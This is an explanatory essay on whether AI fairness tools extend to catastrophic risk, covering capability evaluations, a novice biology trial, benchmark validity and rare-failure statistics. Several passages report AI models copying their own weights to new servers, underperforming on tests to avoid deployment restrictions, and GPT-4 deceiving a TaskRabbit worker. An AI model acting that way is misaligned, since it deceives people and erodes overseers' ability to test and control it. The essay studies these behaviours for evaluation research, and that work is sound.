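# Can the tools of AI fairness and accountability be extended to catastrophic risk?

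## What the tools are and what catastrophic risk asks of them

Researchers who study fairness and accountability in computing have developed four main tools against harm from automated systems: bias tests, documentation, impact assessments and audits. They designed these tools to address discrimination and similar wrongs in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine. Other researchers, and now many governments, also worry that AI could cause harm on a far larger scale, up to human extinction. It is partly an open question how far the same tools can address that risk.

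In 2023 the executive committee of the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) published a one-paragraph statement, which more than 250 researchers and practitioners signed. "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future," they wrote, and they called on policymakers to deploy those tools fully. Their examples of harm were faulty or biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They also claimed that their research had long anticipated the harmful effects of AI systems at every level of complexity and capability.

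Read literally, that claim also covers the most capable systems. But the signatories did not mention catastrophe, and they named no tool, though they came close when they mentioned research on how to "design, audit, or resist" AI systems. They included Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for their studies of racial and gender bias in commercial face analysis. Roman Yampolskiy, David Krueger and Andrew Critch, who have written about AI as a threat to human survival, also signed, as did Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People who disagree a good deal about AI could all sign the text, perhaps because it was so general.

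### Two communities, two kinds of risk

The signatories came from two research communities. The FAccT community, named after its conference, includes researchers and practitioners who work on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The AI safety community works mainly on preventing severe harm from capable AI systems, including the loss of human control over them.

Research on AI ethics and research on AI safety overlap surprisingly little. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and a sister conference on AI ethics with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the inability to contest automated decisions appeared almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks appeared almost only in the safety papers. By their count, 95.4% of the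 papers neither engaged seriously with the other field's positions nor combined its concerns with their own. A language model classified the papers, and the two researchers checked 272 of its judgements, revising some of their own when its reasons persuaded them. The decimal place therefore means little, but no plausible error rate would close a gap that large.

Researchers disagree about where the border between AI fairness and AI safety should run and whose risks deserve attention. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that "AI safety" should cover all work on preventing harm from AI, including bias and privacy, but they concede that many researchers reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. The narrower usage is more convenient for asking whether tools from one field can be used in the other.

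Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or comparable damage to society. Existential risk is its extreme case. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) introduced the standard definition, which is a risk whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) restated the definition and specified *premature* extinction. That word matters because, as *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) points out, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and only an early end is a catastrophe in a sense that bears on decisions. A war that killed most people alive would be catastrophic, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never recover.

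Misuse is one way AI might contribute to such outcomes, and the usual example is a person with little training who makes a biological weapon with a model's help. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

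In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. This can happen without a malicious user. A hypothetical system with access to cloud computing might copy itself onto other servers, hide this from its monitors and obstruct attempts to shut it down. In at least one laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied what the experiment presented as its own code and weights to new servers. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control, and reported that experts disagree widely about whether later ones will.

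### The four tools in a hiring system

Suppose a city government buys a program that reads job applications, scores them and passes the best to a recruiter.

A bias test compares the program's selection rates or error rates across groups of people. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply and the program selects 80 women and 120 men, the selection rates are 8% and 12%, so the women's rate is two thirds of the men's. A tester who knows which applicants were qualified can also compare error rates, such as how often the program turned down qualified women and qualified men, and may get a different result from the one selection rates give.

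Documentation lets a buyer read such results. A model card is a developer's published report on a model, covering its uses, test results and limits. In a card for the hiring program, the developer might state that it trained the program on applications for office jobs in one country and never tested it on manual trades. The card would also include a table of performance figures for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls that table the "single most useful ethical artefact" a developer can produce. A single average would hide the difference between groups that the city needs to know about.

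An impact assessment documents, before a system is used, its expected effects on people and the planned responses. Reisman and colleagues proposed a version for algorithms in 2018, modeled on environmental assessment. A city planning to use a hiring program would write down what the program is for, who is likely to apply, which of them might lose out, who will oversee it and what happens if it goes wrong. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires roughly this of public bodies that deploy certain high-risk systems. Among private deployers, it mainly covers credit and insurance scoring, so a company that bought the same program to hire its own staff would generally not be covered.

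In an audit, someone able to report the result checks a system or organisation against a stated standard or claim. Auditors can work inside the organisation or outside it. An outside auditor who cannot see a system's code can still submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the outcomes. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) traces this kind of auditing to field studies in the social sciences and to technical work on probing algorithms whose inner workings are hidden.

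### When information becomes accountability

All four tools produce information, which is different from accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The paper is about European Union institutions, but the definition fits companies just as well. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a professional body. The consequences can be fines, a veto or just a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, exposes mismanagement and leaves parliament to apply pressure.

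Transparency alone does not meet this definition. If the vendor of the hiring program posts its model card online but nobody is entitled to question it, the vendor has informed the public without being accountable to anyone. The card becomes part of an accountability relation once a regulator can ask why it contains no figures for older applicants and can suspend sales until the vendor adds them. Bovens insisted that the *possibility* of consequences, whether or not anybody imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information.

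He also described what he called the problem of many hands, which already arises in the hiring case. The vendor built the model, the city set the cut-off score and a recruiter accepted the ranking. A rejected applicant may find that each of them can blame the other two.

### Five assumptions

When people use the four tools on a hiring program, they can assume five things, at least roughly, that are harder to assume for catastrophic risk. They can observe the harm, it happens often enough to count, they can identify and consult the affected people, the program behaves in a test as it does in use, and somebody can remedy the harm afterwards. This list is a working framework, not one established in the literature, and parts of it are shaky even for hiring, where a rejected applicant seldom learns how the program treated anyone else.

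The city's records contain every rejection, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Researchers instead look for a precondition, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, and infer the danger from that. For risks that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues describe evidence from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Catastrophes that build up slowly from ordinary harms would leave more to observe. It can still be reasonable to worry about a harm nobody has observed. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because in his view a risk depends on what people know when they have to decide.

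Measures that rely on counting outcomes are even harder to extend to catastrophic risk. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which works through a case of résumé screening, found that only one of 21 metrics commonly used to assess the fairness of hiring tools can quantify probabilistic uncertainty. A tester with thousands of applications can often leave that uncertainty unmeasured because the rates are fairly stable. An event that has never happened provides no such rates, so most of what a tester can report is uncertainty.

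Bostrom draws on an argument by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg that makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts estimate the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their analysis contains a serious error, in which case the true chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of error then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the original estimate. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the analysts were wrong, and a more precise calculation of the same kind would not reduce it.

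Safety engineers commonly rate a hazard by combining its probability with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Simply multiplying the two then gives an infinite score for any probability above zero, so a system with a one in ten chance of ending civilisation scores the same as one with a one in ten billion chance. The paper takes this as a reason to make risk assessment more rigorous and context-specific rather than abandon it. That seems right, but it means the familiar scoring grid is not enough on its own.

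The people affected by a hiring program are its applicants, and the city can ask them what they think. The victims of an engineered pathogen might live anywhere and might never have used the model that helped make it. Bostrom counts all or almost all future generations among the victims of existential risk, and nobody can consult them. Living people can speak about risks to everyone, for instance through elected governments, but they do so as members of the public, not as an identifiable group with particular experience of the system. This may be why Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found participatory methods almost entirely absent from the safety literature.

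Paired testing works because the hiring program gives an application the same score whether an auditor or a job-seeker sent it. Testers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, can no longer assume that a model will behave the same way in a test as in real use. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish between the two. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

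The last assumption is that harm can be remedied and learned from. The city can reconsider a rejected applicant, pay compensation and have the vendor retrain the model, and it learns from each complaint where to look next. Bostrom argued that seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is unworkable for existential risk, because nobody would be left to learn. He added that humanity cannot necessarily rely on institutions that grew out of experience with other dangers. That seems to answer the claim, made twenty-one years later, that the tools already exist, but only in part, because some institutions do plan for disasters they have not yet had. In the 1970s, for example, nuclear power experts were analysing how likely catastrophic events were and whether anyone could manage them. Bostrom's point counts most against tools that need failures in order to improve.

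### Three meanings of "extend"

Whether the FAccT signatories were right also depends on what it means to extend a tool. The most literal meaning is to use the same tool unchanged. A frontier model that screens job applications can discriminate like any other program, and the ordinary bias test will detect it, but that test doesn't measure whether the model can help somebody make a weapon.

In a looser sense, extending a tool means applying the same method to new content. The developer still publishes a model card, but adds the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The assessor still writes a forecast before release, but about pathogens and cyberattacks instead of job applicants. Most of the interesting cases are of this kind. They are also the easiest to misjudge, because a document can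 keep the same headings when the evidence under them is much weaker.

Another option is to keep only the institutional principle that those who build a dangerous system must explain themselves to a body that can question them and impose consequences. The techniques may then be unrelated to hiring audits. For example, a regulator might demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions, and refuse permission if the argument fails.

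The five assumptions affect these meanings differently. A model that behaves differently when tested undermines both an old tool and an adapted method, because both depend on what the tester sees. The principle still applies, since a regulator can ask the company why anyone should believe its results. Irreversible harm is a problem for the principle itself, because accountability in Bovens's sense is retrospective and no forum would exist after an extinction. But a forum judges past conduct, which can include how a company trained and tested a model that has not yet caused a catastrophe. Bovens also observed that actors who expect a hostile judgement tend to adjust their behaviour in advance. For the worst risks, then, the company must explain its conduct, and the forum must question the company and be able to impose consequences, while somebody can still stop the system.

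## From testing for bias to testing for dangerous capabilities

Of the four tools, the bias test has led most directly to a practice in frontier AI. When researchers from several AI companies and universities proposed tests for dangerous capabilities in 2023, they presented these as an extension of existing tests, including those for gender and racial bias. The two kinds of test have a similar structure, and going through a bias test in detail makes it easier to see where they differ.

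### A bias test, step by step

A tester decides which groups to compare, which outcome matters and how to measure it, then gathers a sample and compares the groups. Any of these choices can hide a problem. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label the person in a photograph as male or female.

They defined groups by combining gender and skin type. They avoided racial categories because these differ between countries and a single category can cover many shades of skin. A dermatologist labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest as lighter and the rest as darker. They then measured the share of each group that a program misclassified.

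Finding a sample took more work. In two existing collections of face photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one of them. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries where women hold a large share of the seats. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set. The programs had these error rates:

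| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first column might have thought all three programs were good enough. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have been misleading, because Face++ did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

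Differences in image quality could not explain the whole gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African members alone, whose portraits were consistent and whose skin types varied widely. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else. The researchers allowed that skin type might be a proxy for facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

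### Ratios and matched pairs

Testers often evaluate programs that select people using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a hiring program selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below four fifths, or 0.80, is a warning sign. New York City's bias-audit law also uses the impact ratio.

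The threshold is a little arbitrary, but it was set before anybody tested this program, so the vendor can't see a ratio of 0.70 and decide that the limit was really 0.65. With only 100 applicants in each group, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.93. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of such samples. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups, but the ratio might still turn out to be above 0.80 over many thousands of applicants.

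The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ, since the groups may have applied with different qualifications. Paired applications, also called matched-pair tests, address this by changing only one attribute. Suppose a tester submits 200 CVs twice each, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The program treats both versions alike in 170 pairs. In the other 30, it favors the man's version 24 times and the woman's 6 times. If the name made no difference, those 30 should split about evenly, and a split this uneven in either direction would occur only about once in 700 tests. The tester can then say that the name changed the outcome, which the selection rates alone could not establish. But a name may also suggest class or age, so the test may not isolate the effect of gender.

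### From groups of people to threats

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed "extending this toolbox" to harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They called for testing both what a model *can* do and what it tends to do. They list dangerous capabilities a model might have, including finding and exploiting software flaws, manipulating people, helping to build weapons, and copying itself to other computers. A tester describes a threat, picks a task to stand in for it, tries to draw out the model's best performance, and compares the result with a threshold. The developer then decides how to respond.

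Anti-discrimination law usually specifies which groups a bias tester should compare, but a capability tester has to imagine who might cause a disaster and where a model would help them. For example, someone with no laboratory training might turn to a model for the know-how to build a virus from a published genetic sequence. Shevlane and colleagues concede that nobody can anticipate every plausible route to extreme harm, especially if a highly capable model could devise its own.

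Testers cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they need a substitute task. The easiest to use is a set of written questions about laboratory problems. To test for manipulation, researchers at Google DeepMind devised a game in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. ARC Evals, an evaluation team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread on their own before their developers released them widely. During the GPT-4 test, the team had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs.

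Drawing out a capability has no real counterpart in bias testing. Bias testers want the program to behave as it does for ordinary applicants, but capability testers want to know the most that a determined user could get out of a model, so they may try many prompts, train the model further, give it tools or remove its safety filters. GPT-3 had been out for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. A low score after casual prompting is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Even a serious effort leaves some doubt, because somebody may find a better technique later, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability.

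As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals itself. They deliberately left aside how likely either is. A developer who gets a worrying result can delay or pause training, restrict the release or tighten security.

The burden of proof can also shift. A hiring program with an impact ratio of 0.81 passes the four-fifths rule, so a tester who suspects discrimination has to find other evidence. But in the 2025 cases that Bengio and colleagues reported, an inconclusive test was enough for developers to add safeguards. That makes sense given the stakes, but a company's decision may then rest mostly on how much uncertainty it will tolerate.

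### A trial with 153 novices

Some practices from bias testing carry over well to capability testing. Testers can break down the results instead of reporting an average, compare people with and without a model while keeping everything else the same, and set the threshold beforehand so that nobody adjusts it to suit a launch date. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did these things in a physical laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

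The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to work out which materials to request.

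Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main measure, which was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers later relaxed the criterion for virus production, but before learning who had been in which group.

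Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models that cut a novice's chances by three quarters and with models that more than double them. The data therefore can't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

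The results for individual tasks are more informative. Of the participants with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and got further through most of the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step.

The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that using a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Under their statistical model, the probability of some benefit was roughly 85%. They devised this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less trust than the measure they registered. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one on a typical task seems unlikely.

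That estimate is for average novices using models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A more skilled user, or one with specialised tools, might gain more. But the trial also simplified some of the tasks and did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so it does not show that even the successful ones could have completed a real project.

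### What the tests measure

By then, frontier models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but they gave novices in the trial little practical help at the bench. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The novices may have asked the wrong questions and been unable to spot wrong answers, or video may simply teach sterile technique better than text does.

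This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea from the social sciences into research on algorithmic fairness. They point out that many systems are meant to measure something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, so someone has to choose an observable stand-in and assume that it tracks the real thing.

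Some American healthcare programs, for example, wanted to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest medical needs, and used the cost of care as a measure of need. The arithmetic was correct, but cost was the wrong measure because Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients picked out by one such model were Black.

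Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity, and they insist that it is always a matter of degree. Applied to a written test of dangerous biology, they become questions like these:

- Do the scores look plausible at all? (*face validity*)
- Do the questions cover the whole ability, including the manual skill that a written test leaves out? (*content validity*)
- Do the scores agree with those from other, well-validated tests of the same ability? (*convergent validity*)
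- Is the test picking up something else, such as general knowledge? (*discriminant validity*)
- Do the scores predict anything outside the test, such as a novice's success in a laboratory? (*predictive validity*)
- Do they support other well-founded ideas about the ability? (*hypothesis validity*)
- What happens when companies and governments act on the scores? (*consequential validity*)

A test can also be disputed because people disagree about the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts use to rate defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The vendor replied that a high rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, because a program like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at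 different rates. The two sides were using different ideas of fairness, and better measurement would not have settled which to prefer.

"Safety" is at least as vague as "fairness". In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They gave each of several dozen models a single capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability. About half the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety.

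Ren and colleagues found that most of the bias benchmarks they tested correlated only weakly with capability, between −0.37 and 0.33. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where a higher score means that a model knows *less*, the correlation for biology was −0.88. They took this to mean that the potential for misuse grows with capability. That may well be true, but the correlation would be the same if the questions mostly measured general scientific knowledge. Neither this result nor another written test of the same kind can distinguish between the two explanations.

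More recent work also casts doubt on the bias benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Their designers may have meant different things by the same word, so the benchmarks aren't necessarily bad, but in that case a company can't treat any one of them as a measure of the concept in general.

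BBQ, a widely used question-answering test for social bias, did particularly badly. Its accuracy score ranked models more like a reasoning test than like the other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. So bias testing can also fail when it is extended from face classifiers to general-purpose models, even though the aim is still to measure bias.

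Coverage is another weakness. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers specified in advance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Some evaluators do test for these abilities, as the ARC Evals work shows, but a reader of public benchmark scores would learn nothing about them.

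Many benchmarks also lack fairly basic safeguards. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues had a contested definition of what they measured, or none. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Without these, the trial by Hong and colleagues would have appeared to show that language models make novices slightly worse at biology.

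### Harm and precondition

Better questions and larger samples would fix some of this, but a capability test would still measure only a precondition for the harm, while a bias test can measure the harm itself.

That contrast is imperfect. A program that mislabels a face may do little damage until somebody acts on the label, and Jacobs and Wallach's examples show that fairness researchers use stand-ins too. COMPAS counts arrests as if they were crimes. But researchers discovered that cost was a poor measure of need by checking the healthcare model against records of patients' actual health. There are no such records for an engineered pandemic.

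Yu and colleagues suggest bringing benchmark scores closer to real-world risk by multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how often users make such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Adjusted for how common each kind of request is in real conversations, the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. The calculation depends on a log of ordinary conversations, and testers have no comparable log for estimating how many people will seriously try to make a biological weapon. The formula also leaves out how bad the result would be.

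For the harm to occur, somebody has to want to cause it, obtain the materials, get the procedure to work and release the product in a way that spreads. If a trial shows that a model doubles the chance of success at the laboratory stage, and nothing else changes, the overall chance doubles too. But the tester still doesn't know whether it rose to two in a million or two in a hundred. The model might also encourage more people to try, which a trial with paid volunteers would not detect.

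A low score can still be useful, because if skilled testers try hard to draw out a capability and fail, that route to catastrophe looks less likely for now. A high score is harder to interpret, as the gap between the written biology tests and the laboratory trial suggests. Shevlane and colleagues also point out that risk depends on things outside the model, such as tools that other people release later and how well society can withstand an attack. These can change while the model stays the same, and repeating the test would then give the same score.

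## Rare failures and models that recognise a test

When a developer adds safeguards to a model because it might help novices make biological weapons, testers have to find out how often those safeguards fail. They also need to know how often a model that works on its own, with access to a company's files or servers, would do harm that nobody asked for. Bias tests measure rates too, but the rates that matter for catastrophe are far lower, which makes them hard to establish by testing.

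### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tester makes n harmful requests and the model refuses every one. If the model's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 1% of the time, and after 3,000, less than 0.1%.

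Bias testers can manage with much less. Suppose a hiring program selects 50% of men and 40% of women, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. In the standard formula, those two choices become the figures 0.84 and 1.96:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385 people in each group.

A large employer might receive that many applications in a week. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million tests if the model fails once. Even then, a model that performs a billion actions a day could fail a thousand times a day. To show that it fails less than once a day, the tester would need three billion tests without a failure, as many actions as the model would perform in its first three days of use.

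Very few of those failures would come close to a catastrophe, since most harmful answers lead to no actual harm. But the serious failures are rarer still, so testing provides even less evidence about them.

### Dependent and unrepresentative tests

A tester is unlikely to write three million different requests. She might write 1,000 and have a program reword each one 3,000 times. If the model treats every version of a request alike, she has only 1,000 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% instead of one in a million.

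The grading can also introduce dependence. Testers often use other models to judge the answers, and a grader that overlooks one type of harmful answer will probably overlook it every time. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of Anthropic's published report on one of its models, points out that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

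Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when they had separate teams write the same program in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reported that this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that were hard for one version tended to be hard for the others. The same caution applies to layered safeguards. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in a thousand will together miss one in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated.

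The tests also have to resemble real use, because small differences can greatly affect the results. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

They also showed how much a tester can miss by asking only once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

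| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models produced the single answers by always picking the most likely next word, so the two columns differ in more than the number of attempts. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with 10,000 attempts per request it may have wrongly flagged some. Even so, a tester who relied on the first column would have thought four of these models were nearly safe.

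### The limits of testing aircraft software

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about aircraft, trains and industrial plants. Civil airliners had to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a thirty-year life.

They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after watching software run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch the software run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

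Other evidence helps less than one might hope. If a development method has produced ten successes in ten attempts, their formula gives the next attempt an 11 in 12 chance of success. A mathematical proof covers a description of the software, which may not match the software itself. Combining such evidence supports a stronger claim, but often one that still falls short of what is needed by orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, an observer can run only 1,000 hours of tests and wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure. She can do so only if she more or less believed it before testing.

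This argument against relying on tests is stronger for frontier AI than it was for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs that change little between versions, so that confidence in an old product carries over to a new one. Frontier AI developers cannot easily follow either recommendation. They replace their models often, and nobody can say exactly how similar a new model is to the last one in the respects that matter.

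The argument doesn't set a fixed limit, though people have often cited it as if it did. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, corrected that reading and noted that cheaper computing had made far longer simulated tests possible. With such long tests, doubts about the test equipment and how the answers are checked matter more than the number of tests. Similarly, the chance that a risk argument is wrong can outweigh the risk it calculates. Littlewood and Strigini also thought that if nobody could show that a requirement had been met, it was better to loosen it openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, than to stretch the technical evidence.

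### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The rule of three counts each test only as a pass or a fail and leaves out how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

For each request in a test set, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it has never given one. They keep the ten highest probabilities and convert each to −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to forecast floods larger than any on record, suggests that these values should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line and extend it to the number of requests they expect in real use.

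Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The line then predicts about 1 in 180 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 50 for the riskiest of 100,000. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures.

The researchers tried this on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest single request were that close. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the converted values.

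These are good results for such small samples, but the method works only under fairly strict conditions. The test requests have to come from the same distribution as the real ones, and users must not be adapting their requests to the model's weaknesses, as a determined attacker would. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, an unlucky test set can skew it. For most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts held up in a smaller check with a broader measure.

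The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, because they needed to check their forecasts. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion actions would mean forecasting six orders of magnitude ahead. They expect the trend to continue, and it may, but nobody has checked it over the range developers most need to know about.

Angell and colleagues carried out the first step, estimating the small probabilities, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers than asking the model again and again would need. They used a technique called importance sampling, in which they alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. For instance, if the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give those same answers, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000.

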